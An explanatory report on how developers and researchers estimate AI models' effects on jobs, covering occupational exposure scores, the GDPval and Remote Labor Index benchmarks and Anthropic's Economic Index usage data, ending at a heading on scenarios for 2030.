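Neither system explicitly calls for developers to estimate a model's effects on jobs before release. The June order is about hacking, and the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The unpublished framework could include economic study, but the order does not call for it.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes negative effects on "society as a whole", which could arguably cover mass unemployment. But the Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The AI Act's employment rules cover AI that employers use to hire or manage people. They impose duties on companies that sell software for ranking job applicants, for example, but do not require the developer of a model that could replace recruiters to estimate how many would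 lose their jobs.

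## GPT-4 and the first estimates of which jobs a model could affect

OpenAI had begun planning research on how its models would affect jobs a year before it released GPT-4, though no law required such estimates. In *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues proposed in March 2022 to start with Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. Codex produced working code for only 28.8% of a set of test problems, and they did not think it threatened large-scale disruption. They wanted to use a weak model to develop methods they could later apply to stronger ones.

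The agenda covers six outcomes: productivity, employment, workers' skills, competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality. It proposes giving Codex to randomly chosen workers or teams and comparing them with those without it, following firms over several years, and watching job advertisements for new skills. It treats a sudden fall in the demand for labour as a safety risk, and lists projected economic effects among the criteria a developer could use to decide "if, when, and how" to release a system. In *Economic impacts*, a call for outside researchers, OpenAI acknowledged that its own decisions about design and deployment could influence these effects. But most of the agenda's methods require a model that people already use, so they could do little to inform that model's release.

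The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card with a short section on economic impacts. OpenAI warned there that GPT-4 or its successors might automate some jobs, push down wages and increase inequality, and expected effects even on work that takes years of training, such as legal services. It cited research in which earlier models had helped people with writing, coding and call-centre work, and promised experiments on workers' performance and surveys of users and firms. The section does not estimate how many jobs GPT-4 could affect or specify a level of expected harm that would have delayed the release.

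OpenAI asked forecasters how different launch plans for GPT-4 would affect the race between AI developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race. The system card describes no similar forecasting exercise for employment.

### How Eloundou and colleagues scored occupations

Within days of GPT-4's release in March 2023, three OpenAI researchers and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania published *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the first widely used estimate of how much work such models could affect. The estimate predates the release, because they did the labelling while ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5 models. It describes language models of that generation in general rather than the finished GPT-4.

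The study uses O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations and lists 19,265 tasks that workers in them perform. For each task, the rater imagines a worker of average skill and considers whether a language model could cut the time the task takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The rater then chooses a label:

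- **E0, no exposure.** The model would not halve the time. Repairing factory equipment is E0, because most of the work needs hands.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone would halve the time, as with translating a text or summarising a document of medium length.
- **E2, exposure with added software.** The model alone would not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would. One example is a program that searches a law firm's past cases and drafts a memo.

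A separate label, E3, covered tasks that needed the model to handle images, but the researchers merged it with E2 in their analysis.

The raters had to assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year. Tasks that required reading a longer document or looking up recent facts therefore counted as E2. Models have since gained both abilities, so a rater today would move some of those tasks to E1.

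The researchers labelled many of the tasks themselves. They also employed people with experience of reviewing OpenAI's models, but these reviewers did not come from a wide range of occupations and often had to judge work they had never done. GPT-4 labelled every task separately, using a slightly different version of the instructions.

### What the headline figures count

Eloundou and colleagues combined the labels into three measures. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta also counts each E2 task as half a task, and zeta counts all E1 and E2 tasks in full. The table applies each measure to an invented occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. The last column shows the study's results for the United States, based on labels assigned by people.

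| Measure | Definition | Invented occupation | US workers in occupations that score at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 2 / 10 = 0.2 | 3% |
| Beta | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | (2 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.4 | 19% |
| Zeta | E1 + E2 | (2 + 4) / 10 = 0.6 | 49% |

The study's best-known result is that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use beta, which counts each E2 task as half an exposed task. The invented occupation therefore reaches the 10% threshold but not the 50% threshold, although a model with suitable software could speed up six of its ten tasks. An occupation with two E2 tasks and eight E0 tasks also reaches the 10% threshold, although the model alone could not halve the time for any of its tasks.

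The estimate therefore depends on the choice of measure more than the headline's wording suggests. With the model alone, 3% of workers had at least half of their tasks exposed, compared with 49% when all the imagined software was included. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in 2024, instead gives both ends of the range, about 1.8% of jobs with the model alone and just over 46% with current and likely future software.

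Exposure was generally higher in better-paid occupations and in those that involve a lot of writing or programming. Human raters gave interpreters, writers and survey researchers some of the highest scores. In 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roofers' helpers, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 rated any task as exposed.

### How far people and GPT-4 agreed

Eloundou and colleagues reported how often GPT-4 and the human raters agreed, and the correlation between their scores. The table adds how often they would have agreed if each side had assigned its labels at random in the proportions it actually used.

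| Measure | Same answer | Expected by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 80.8% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Beta | 65.6% | 39% | 0.59 |
| Zeta | 82.1% | 50% | 0.65 |

People labelled only about 15% of tasks E1 and GPT-4 about 14%, so the 80.8% agreement on alpha mostly reflects tasks that neither labelled E1. The published averages imply that both chose E1 for only about 5% of tasks, which means GPT-4 agreed with roughly a third of the E1 labels people gave. Alpha is the measure most relevant to a release decision, because it concerns the model itself rather than software that others might build, but it also had the least agreement beyond chance.

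The agreement is also not fully independent, because the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of their own. A second version of the instructions lowered the average occupation's score from 0.33 to 0.26. People's scores and GPT-4's were much closer when averaged over whole occupations, since many differences on single tasks cancel out. But with E2 counted in full, every task was exposed in 15 occupations according to people's scores and in 86 according to GPT-4's.

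### From shorter tasks to fewer jobs

Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as potential economic impact, without distinguishing between a model that helps workers and one that replaces them. They made no forecast of how quickly firms would adopt the technology. To get from their scores to employment, one needs several more quantities, which a simple formula can show:

*H* = *q* × (1 − *a* × *e* / 2)

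Here *e* is the share of an occupation's working time spent on exposed tasks, *a* is the share of that work for which firms use the model, and *q* is output relative to before. *H* is the hours of labour needed relative to before, assuming that the model halves the time wherever firms use it. If *e* is 50%, *a* is 40% and output stays the same, *H* is 0.90, so firms need 10% fewer hours. If output rises by 11%, they need as many hours as before. If firms used the model for all the exposed work, hours would fall by 25%, and output would have to rise by a third to bring them back to their earlier level.

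The study measures none of these quantities directly. Even *e* differs from the published scores, which count tasks rather than time, so a task that fills most of the day can have the same weight as one that takes an hour a week. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that this gave barbers a surprisingly high score.

Adoption depends on trust, regulation and habit as well as on what a model can do. A lawyer who must check every citation in a model's memo may save much less than half of the time the task usually takes. Some tasks labelled E2, such as negotiating a contract, would require several people to change how they work. When Brookings reviewed the research in 2026, fewer than a fifth of US firms were using AI in any capacity, according to a Census Bureau survey.

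It also depends on cost, though some evidence suggests that cost is not much of an obstacle. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, to follow firms that had hired freelancers online before ChatGPT. The firms that had relied on freelancers most spent only three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic for each dollar they cut from spending on freelance platforms. The next group spent 30 cents more. These figures leave out other AI suppliers and the staff needed to run the tools, and the heaviest users of freelancers already differed from the rest before ChatGPT. Still, the figures suggest that firms can replace some kinds of work cheaply. Stevens cautions that this does not imply a fall in total employment, since demand for other workers may grow.

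Demand determines *q*, because lower prices may or may not bring in more orders. New tasks could also add work that the formula leaves out. O\*NET describes occupations as they are now, so a score based on it cannot include jobs that the technology creates. Brookings notes that new occupations contributed to employment growth in earlier waves of technological change.

The formula also treats tasks as separate, but in practice one often depends on another. Eloundou and colleagues accepted that if jobs cannot be broken down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by Demirer and others that treats production as a chain of steps. Two jobs with the same exposure score may then differ in how much a firm gains from using a model. If the model can do three steps in a row, the firm may hand over all three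 and redesign the job around the rest. If the same three steps alternate with ones that need a person, someone has to check and pass on the work each time, and the firm may gain little.

### Newer models as raters

Researchers have since repeated the labelling with newer models and found that the results depend heavily on which model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models the same tasks and the 2023 instructions. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Progress in AI since 2023 cannot explain these differences, because the three models rated the same work at about the same time. Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work.

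The choice of rater can also change conclusions about employment. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effect on jobs by county, one model's scores produced a statistically significant negative effect, while another's produced a positive effect that was not significant. In a separate article, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin argues that public institutions should state this uncertainty explicitly instead of treating the numbers as precise.

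The estimates also depend heavily on how much credit to give for software that does not exist yet. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built a new index by having seven open models rate the tasks with access to current news and research. They then weighted the models' answers to fit records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 at different weights for E2 tasks. The 2023 column uses GPT-4's labels, so it is not directly comparable with the 19% above.

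| Weight on E2 | 2023 scores | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in alpha) | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 (as in beta) | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 (as in zeta) | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Changing one weight in the formula moves the 2023 result from 5.5 million workers to 74.1 million. The weight also determines whether the newer index finds more or less exposure than the old one. Mouchel and colleagues regard the weight as a value judgement that no data can settle. Later evidence can at least show which of the imagined software tools were built and used by companies, but it arrives too late for an estimate made before a release.

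The ranking of occupations is more stable than the totals. With half weight on E2, the rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the new index is about 0.92. Some scores still changed a lot, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model score and an older measure that links AI's abilities to the abilities each occupation needs.

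Lund and colleagues, by contrast, cite work by Frank and others in which scores from the past decade were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, correlated with each other. The two findings are compatible because the comparison by Frank and others included a 2017 study of automation in general. A job that looks easy to automate with robots and conventional software may include few tasks that a language model could do.

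### What the scores have predicted

By 2026 researchers had used exposure scores in many studies of employment, with conflicting results. One study reviewed by Brookings used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment had fallen more for young workers in more exposed occupations, with little difference for older ones. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in 2025, used a public household survey and found that unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations. They got broadly the same results with five measures of exposure, so the choice of score is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

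Both findings could be true. Young people are a small part of most occupations, so firms could hire fewer of them while the occupation as a whole does well. The household survey is too small to show such a drop in hiring reliably for narrow age groups. Manning and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2022, that Codex could reduce demand for junior programmers and increase it for senior engineers. An exposure score cannot show this difference because it is the same for everyone in an occupation.

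The decline in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have started it, though AI may have added to it later. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found this using the 2023 scores. Another study in the Brookings review found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall earlier in 2022, and suggested rising interest rates as the cause. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* notes that the researchers behind the ADP study now also attribute declines before 2024 mainly to the wider economy.

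In the work by Frank and others that Lund and colleagues cite, no single exposure score predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well, but five together explained 29.8% of the variation. Combining scores helps identify occupations worth watching, but it doesn't show that AI caused the unemployment, because exposed occupations also differ from others in ways such as how easily people can work from home and how much firms over-hired during the pandemic.

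The kind of work a model takes over may matter more than the amount. Lund and colleagues describe a study of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries, which used beta as its main measure. Advertisements for highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1%, but only automation that lowered the expertise a job requires predicted stagnant wages and job losses. An accountant's job could have the same beta whether a model does the routine data entry, which leaves work that still needs an accountant, or the difficult judgements, which lets the firm hire someone with less training and pay them less.

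Equitable Growth calls exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement. That is fair when the scores are used to draw conclusions about employment, but researchers can test the underlying claim that a model can halve the time a task takes at equal quality. They can time people doing the task with and without the model and have someone else grade the results. Eloundou and colleagues did not do this, but they recommended that later studies examine what models could do in real work, as OpenAI began to do with its GDPval test in 2025.

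## GDPval: comparing models with professionals on paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests models more directly than exposure scores do, because models carry out professional tasks and experts grade the results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that data on adoption and growth arrive late, because past technologies took years or decades to spread. But a developer can run GDPval before releasing a model.

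### How OpenAI chose the tasks

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including finance, healthcare, manufacturing and government. Within each sector, it selected up to five occupations that had the highest total wages and that it considered mainly digital. It counted an occupation as mainly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks. Workers in the 44 selected occupations, which range from lawyers and software developers to registered nurses and police supervisors, earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

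The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in these occupations, and 14 on average. Each task is based on the writer's own work and consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that a professional made in response. In one example, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn rough notes and screenshots into a branded PDF that explains how to book members' lodging. Reviewers checked each of the 1,320 tasks at least three times.

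OpenAI released the requests and reference files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and its published results come from these tasks. Half of them take a professional five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours.

### Blind comparison and the 50% line

Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work produced in response. For the main results, each model attempted every public task three times and three experts judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so a developer would struggle to repeat them all in the last days before a launch. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

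The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was better than the professional's (a win) or as good (a tie). Treating 50% as parity, as readers often do, slightly overstates the model's performance because ties count in its favor. If two equally good professionals were compared and graders called 20% of the comparisons ties, each would win 40% and score 60%.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if it favored the model, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it favored the professional, then subtracted the difference between two verdicts' scores from 1. The grader's average agreement with experts was 66%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 71%. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, so the gap between the grader and the experts is more significant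 than it looks.

The automated grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when it graded OpenAI's stronger models. Earlier research had found that models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, for reasons such as a need for internet access. It still recommends using expert graders.

### Scores in 2025 and since

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares, and a longer prompt with instructions to inspect its files as images removed them. The prompt and similar improvements raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points, so its original score was low partly because of poor elicitation.

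The researchers' 2026 poster on *GDPval* reports that experts compared the work of models and professionals blind, and that the best model won or tied about 74% of the comparisons. If that model were only as good as the professionals, 48% of the comparisons would have to be ties, so it was probably better than them on these tasks, by the graders' standards.

Comparable scores for the newest models are harder to find. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists seven tests of professional work, none of which is GDPval. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has no GDPval score either. OpenAI put the 220 requests online in 2025, so later models may also have been trained on them.

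The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adaptation called GDPval-AA, which ranks models by Elo rating. On the second version, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means graders would prefer Astra's work to Sol's in about 44% of direct comparisons. The announcement does not state whether people or a model did the grading. The Elo gap also does not show how often either model's work matches a professional's.

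Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, which may explain part of the drop. On another of the firm's tests, which imitates projects lasting several weeks, Astra's analysis improved but its presentation got worse. A grader who cares about well-designed slides could therefore prefer the older model even though the newer one analyzes better.

Developers have cited such ratings when launching models. In its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported a GDPval-AA score of 1932 points for the model and 1890 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*.

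### When using a model saves time

GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a professional. This figure leaves out the time someone needs to check the work, and to redo it if it is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues include both in a simple formula:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* is the expert's review time, *w* is the model's success rate and *H* is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. Suppose *H* is 400 minutes, *R* is 100 minutes and *M* is close to zero.

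- With a success rate of 50%, the expected time is 100 + 0.5 × 400 = 300 minutes, a saving of 100.
- With a success rate of 20%, it is 100 + 0.8 × 400 = 420 minutes, so the expert would have been faster without the model.
- The break-even success rate is *R*/*H*, or 25%.

The measured averages were close to these, at 404 minutes for the task and 109 for the review, so the break-even point is about 27%. The table shows the formula's results for OpenAI's models.

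| Model | Success rate | Expected time | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |

The 90-fold advantage in raw speed shrinks to 12%. If the expert could keep requesting new attempts, each with the same 39% chance of success, the average time would fall to about 290 minutes. The researchers consider this estimate too pessimistic, because people improve their instructions after a failure. It could also be too optimistic, because a model that failed because it can't do a task will probably fail again.

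The formula also sets a strict standard by assuming that the expert redoes the whole task whenever the model's version is not better than a professional's. When other experts reviewed some of GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but subpar, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert redid only the work rated bad or catastrophic, they would redo at most 18% of tasks, and the average time would fall to about 185 minutes. GPT-5 would then save more than half of the expert's time, compared with 11% under the stricter standard.

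Errors that the reviewer misses have the opposite effect. In the example with a 50% success rate, suppose that the expert overlooks a serious error in 2% of all tasks. At first this makes the process look faster, because nobody redoes those tasks:

100 + 0.48 × 400 = 292 minutes

But if each missed error later takes 5,400 minutes (90 hours) to fix, that adds 108 minutes to the average task and cancels the whole saving. More harmful errors, such as wrong diagnoses, would make using the model a net loss. These numbers are invented, and professionals make serious mistakes too, so only the additional errors count against the model. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts labeled about 3% of the GPT-5 failures they re-examined as catastrophic, or roughly 2% of all its work before any review.

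### What the tasks leave out

GDPval covers only work done on a computer that ends in a finished product. The registered nurse tasks in the test are paperwork, so a high score on them doesn't measure how well a model would care for patients. The test also excludes tasks that require talking to other people, handling personal data, using a company's proprietary software or drawing on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The model never has to answer a client's follow-up question or take responsibility if the work is wrong. The public set covers only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for the chosen occupations.

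Another simplification is that each request contains nearly everything the model needs. In most jobs, part of the skill is working out what the task is and where to find the information. OpenAI tested the effect of giving less context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

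Epoch AI went further by giving models its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the models have to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small research organisation is not typical of the economy, but its staff are well placed to judge whether work meets the standard they expect of a colleague.

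### The Remote Labor Index

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI independently of OpenAI built a test of whole freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for $41 on average. The final set has 240 projects in areas such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5), and most include a real client's brief and the product the freelancer delivered. All but 10 remain secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

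Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judges the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's. The table shows how quickly the rate has risen, and the last column gives each rate as a number of projects.

| Reported | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
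|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| October 2025 | Manus, the best agent at the time | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

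Anthropic published the November figures when it launched its own model, and it refers readers to the system card for the methods. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project, so their order means little, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

Part of the rise comes from better elicitation. In the first round, each agent could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

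The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the judge's pass rate on four older systems matched the human rate of about 3%, then used it on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. The judge still ranked models in nearly the right order.

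For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge can miss this without opening the 3D file in the right program, which AI judges often cannot do reliably. A developer that relied on an automated grader shortly before a release could therefore overstate a new model's abilities most when the model had learned to produce work that only looks finished.

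### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5 had a success rate of 39.0% in OpenAI's analysis of GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the model with a paid professional, so the index's stricter standard for accepting work explains less of the gap than one might expect.

The kind of work matters more, because GDPval asks mostly for reports, spreadsheets, slides and similar office products, while many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, animation or sound. In 2025 one agent delivered eight seconds of video to a client who had asked for eight minutes, and 17.6% of the AI deliverables had problems such as corrupt or empty files. The few successes included audio editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts. The index also excludes back-end programming, which is some of the work that models do best, because evaluators cannot easily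 judge it on a web page.

Length is a less convincing explanation, although the freelance projects are longer. Models did worse on GDPval tasks that take people more time, but their success rate on the index did not fall as projects got longer. Models could finish some digital art or code in minutes where a person would need hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

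The grading also pulls the two results apart. GDPval's experts did not know which product came from a person, while evaluators for the index see the freelancer's version labelled as the reference, which may make them harder on the AI. GDPval also averages individual verdicts, and disagreement between graders moves a weak model's average towards 50%. Suppose that there are no ties and that graders pick the worse product 18% of the time. Two graders would then agree in about 70% of cases, close to the level OpenAI measured. A model that was truly better on 20% of tasks would seem better on 31%:

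0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 0.18 ≈ 31%

In the index, a majority vote removes some of these accidental successes. For a related measure of cost, Mazeika and colleagues audited every AI product that had passed, which could remove successes but not add any. They report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds because nearly every product failed. Two people who each passed 3% of the products at random would agree 94% of the time.

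Mazeika and colleagues read GDPval as evidence that models can help professionals, and their own index as a measure of whether models can complete a project alone. That reading fits the 2025 results, when a lawyer might have used GPT-5's draft but few clients would have accepted its floor plans. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had completed 41.3% of the index's projects, which gave freelancers much more reason to worry. The index leaves out tutoring, project management and any other work in which the client expects to deal with a person, so 41.3% is not the share of freelance jobs that AI could take over.

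## Anthropic's usage data and scenarios: studying the economy between releases

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test models on work that researchers chose. Before a release, a developer can't know which tasks people will bring to a model, how much of the work they will hand over, or whether their employers will hire fewer people as a result. Anthropic has collected evidence on these questions since January 2025 from records of how people use Claude, and publishes it as the Anthropic Economic Index. This evidence comes from models already in use, so it can inform a later release only if people use the next model in roughly the same way.

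### How Anthropic turns conversations into data

For *Economic primitives*, its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) took a random sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer app. It took another million records from its API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software. To protect privacy, Claude itself reads the anonymised transcripts, matches each one to a task in the O\*NET database of occupations, and answers set questions about it. Some of the questions concern:

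- **Complexity.** How long would a professional need without AI, and how long did the user need with Claude?
- **Autonomy.** How much did Claude decide for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5? Translating a paragraph scores low even if the user hands over the whole job, because there is little to decide.
- **Success.** Did Claude complete the task, in its own assessment?

Anthropic also separates automation, in which the user hands a task over, from augmentation, in which the user works on it with Claude.

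| Measure, November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Time a professional would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Successful | 67% | 49% |
| Related to work | 46% | 74% |
| Automated | 45% | about 75% |

Claude.ai probably speeds people up by less than the factor of about 12 implied by the first two rows. Both times are Claude's estimates, a third of the conversations did not succeed, and a transcript does not show how long someone later spent checking the result. On GDPval, accounting for checking and failed attempts reduced a 90-fold speed advantage to 12%.

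The success rates are also uncertain. A transcript rarely shows whether a program worked once the user installed it, and each API record contains only one request and one answer. Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback. It is confident that the measures are directionally accurate, but does not consider any of them exact.

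### Why the reports are not a before-and-after test

Anthropic took the January report's sample from November 13 to 20, 2025, just before it released Claude Opus 4.5. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March report, sampled conversations from February 5 to 12. Between the two samples, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations. The average hourly wage of workers who do the tasks people brought to Claude fell from $49.30 to $47.90. If Opus 4.5 had caused these changes, a more capable model would have led people to bring Claude less valuable work.

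Other changes are a better explanation. Programmers were moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic Anthropic counts under the API. Students in some countries were on winter break, and a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, so the share for work stayed at about 46%. The February sample also covered several models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 as the sampling began, and paying users chose an Opus model for only 51% of their conversations.

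A change in who uses Claude can also hide an improvement in the model. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often when the kinds of task were the same. If experienced users succeed 70% of the time and newer ones 65%, and the newer users' share of conversations rises from 30% to 60%, the overall success rate falls from 68.5% to 67% even with the same model.

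A better comparison would be an A/B test of the new model against the old one, like OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update. Neither report includes one. In its June report, Anthropic replaced the week-long samples with continuous sampling, so the days before and after a launch can be compared. But it also changed its methods and added data from Claude Code and Cowork, another agent product, so the June report is harder to compare with the earlier ones.

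The June data suggest that the product can matter more than the model. When people had Claude write a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code overall, and 0.26 points higher when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models. A developer could therefore change how much work people hand over by releasing a new interface for an old model, and tests of the model alone would miss this.

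### Observed exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) combines the usage data with older estimates of what AI could do. Its measure, observed exposure, uses O\*NET's lists of tasks for about 800 occupations, the Economic Index, and the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. A task counts only if it is rated feasible and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Automated use gets full weight and assisted use gets half. The researchers then average the task scores in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

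Take an invented occupation whose workers spend 30% of their time on tasks that people hand over to Claude and 20% on tasks that people do with its help. Another 20% goes on feasible tasks that rarely appear in the data, and 30% on tasks rated infeasible. Its observed exposure is

0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40

although 70% of the work is rated feasible.

Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, while data entry workers score 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero. A task counts as covered once use passes a minimum level, even if most programmers still do it themselves, so the programmers' score does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of their work.

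Anthropic found that 97% of the tasks observed in its first four Index reports fell into categories rated feasible. This supports the 2023 ratings, since people rarely used Claude for work that the raters had thought impossible. It does not show that people will automate all the feasible tasks. If 500 of 1,000 tasks were feasible and people used Claude for 97 of them and 3 others, 97% of the observed tasks would be feasible, but people would be using Claude for only about 19% of the feasible ones.

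The gap between feasible and observed use is also wide. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated feasible, but observed exposure was 33%. Observed exposure counts assisted use at half weight, so Claude could have had significant use in up to 66% of the work, still well below 94%. Eloundou and colleagues also rated authorising drug refills fully feasible, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Anthropic writes that use will grow to cover the feasible tasks, but the 97% figure is not evidence for that.

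### Little effect on unemployment, and a possible slowdown in hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory used a US household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had zero exposure. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimated that the method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment among exposed workers was about 3%, so even a rise to 3.5% could have gone undetected.

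There was weaker evidence of trouble among young people. Those aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. Older workers saw no such fall. Some of the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different work or gone back to school, so the result does not show that AI left them unemployed. But the survey often lists no occupation for people looking for their first job, so the unemployment comparison could miss them.

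A later study by Anthropic is more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its business customers, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese news report. Workers had lost jobs to automation at only two of the companies, but about two-thirds said they had hired less because of AI, while ten said they had hired more. The sample is too small and unusual to give a national rate, but the answers show how employment could change without much effect on unemployment among experienced workers.

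### Three scenarios for 2030

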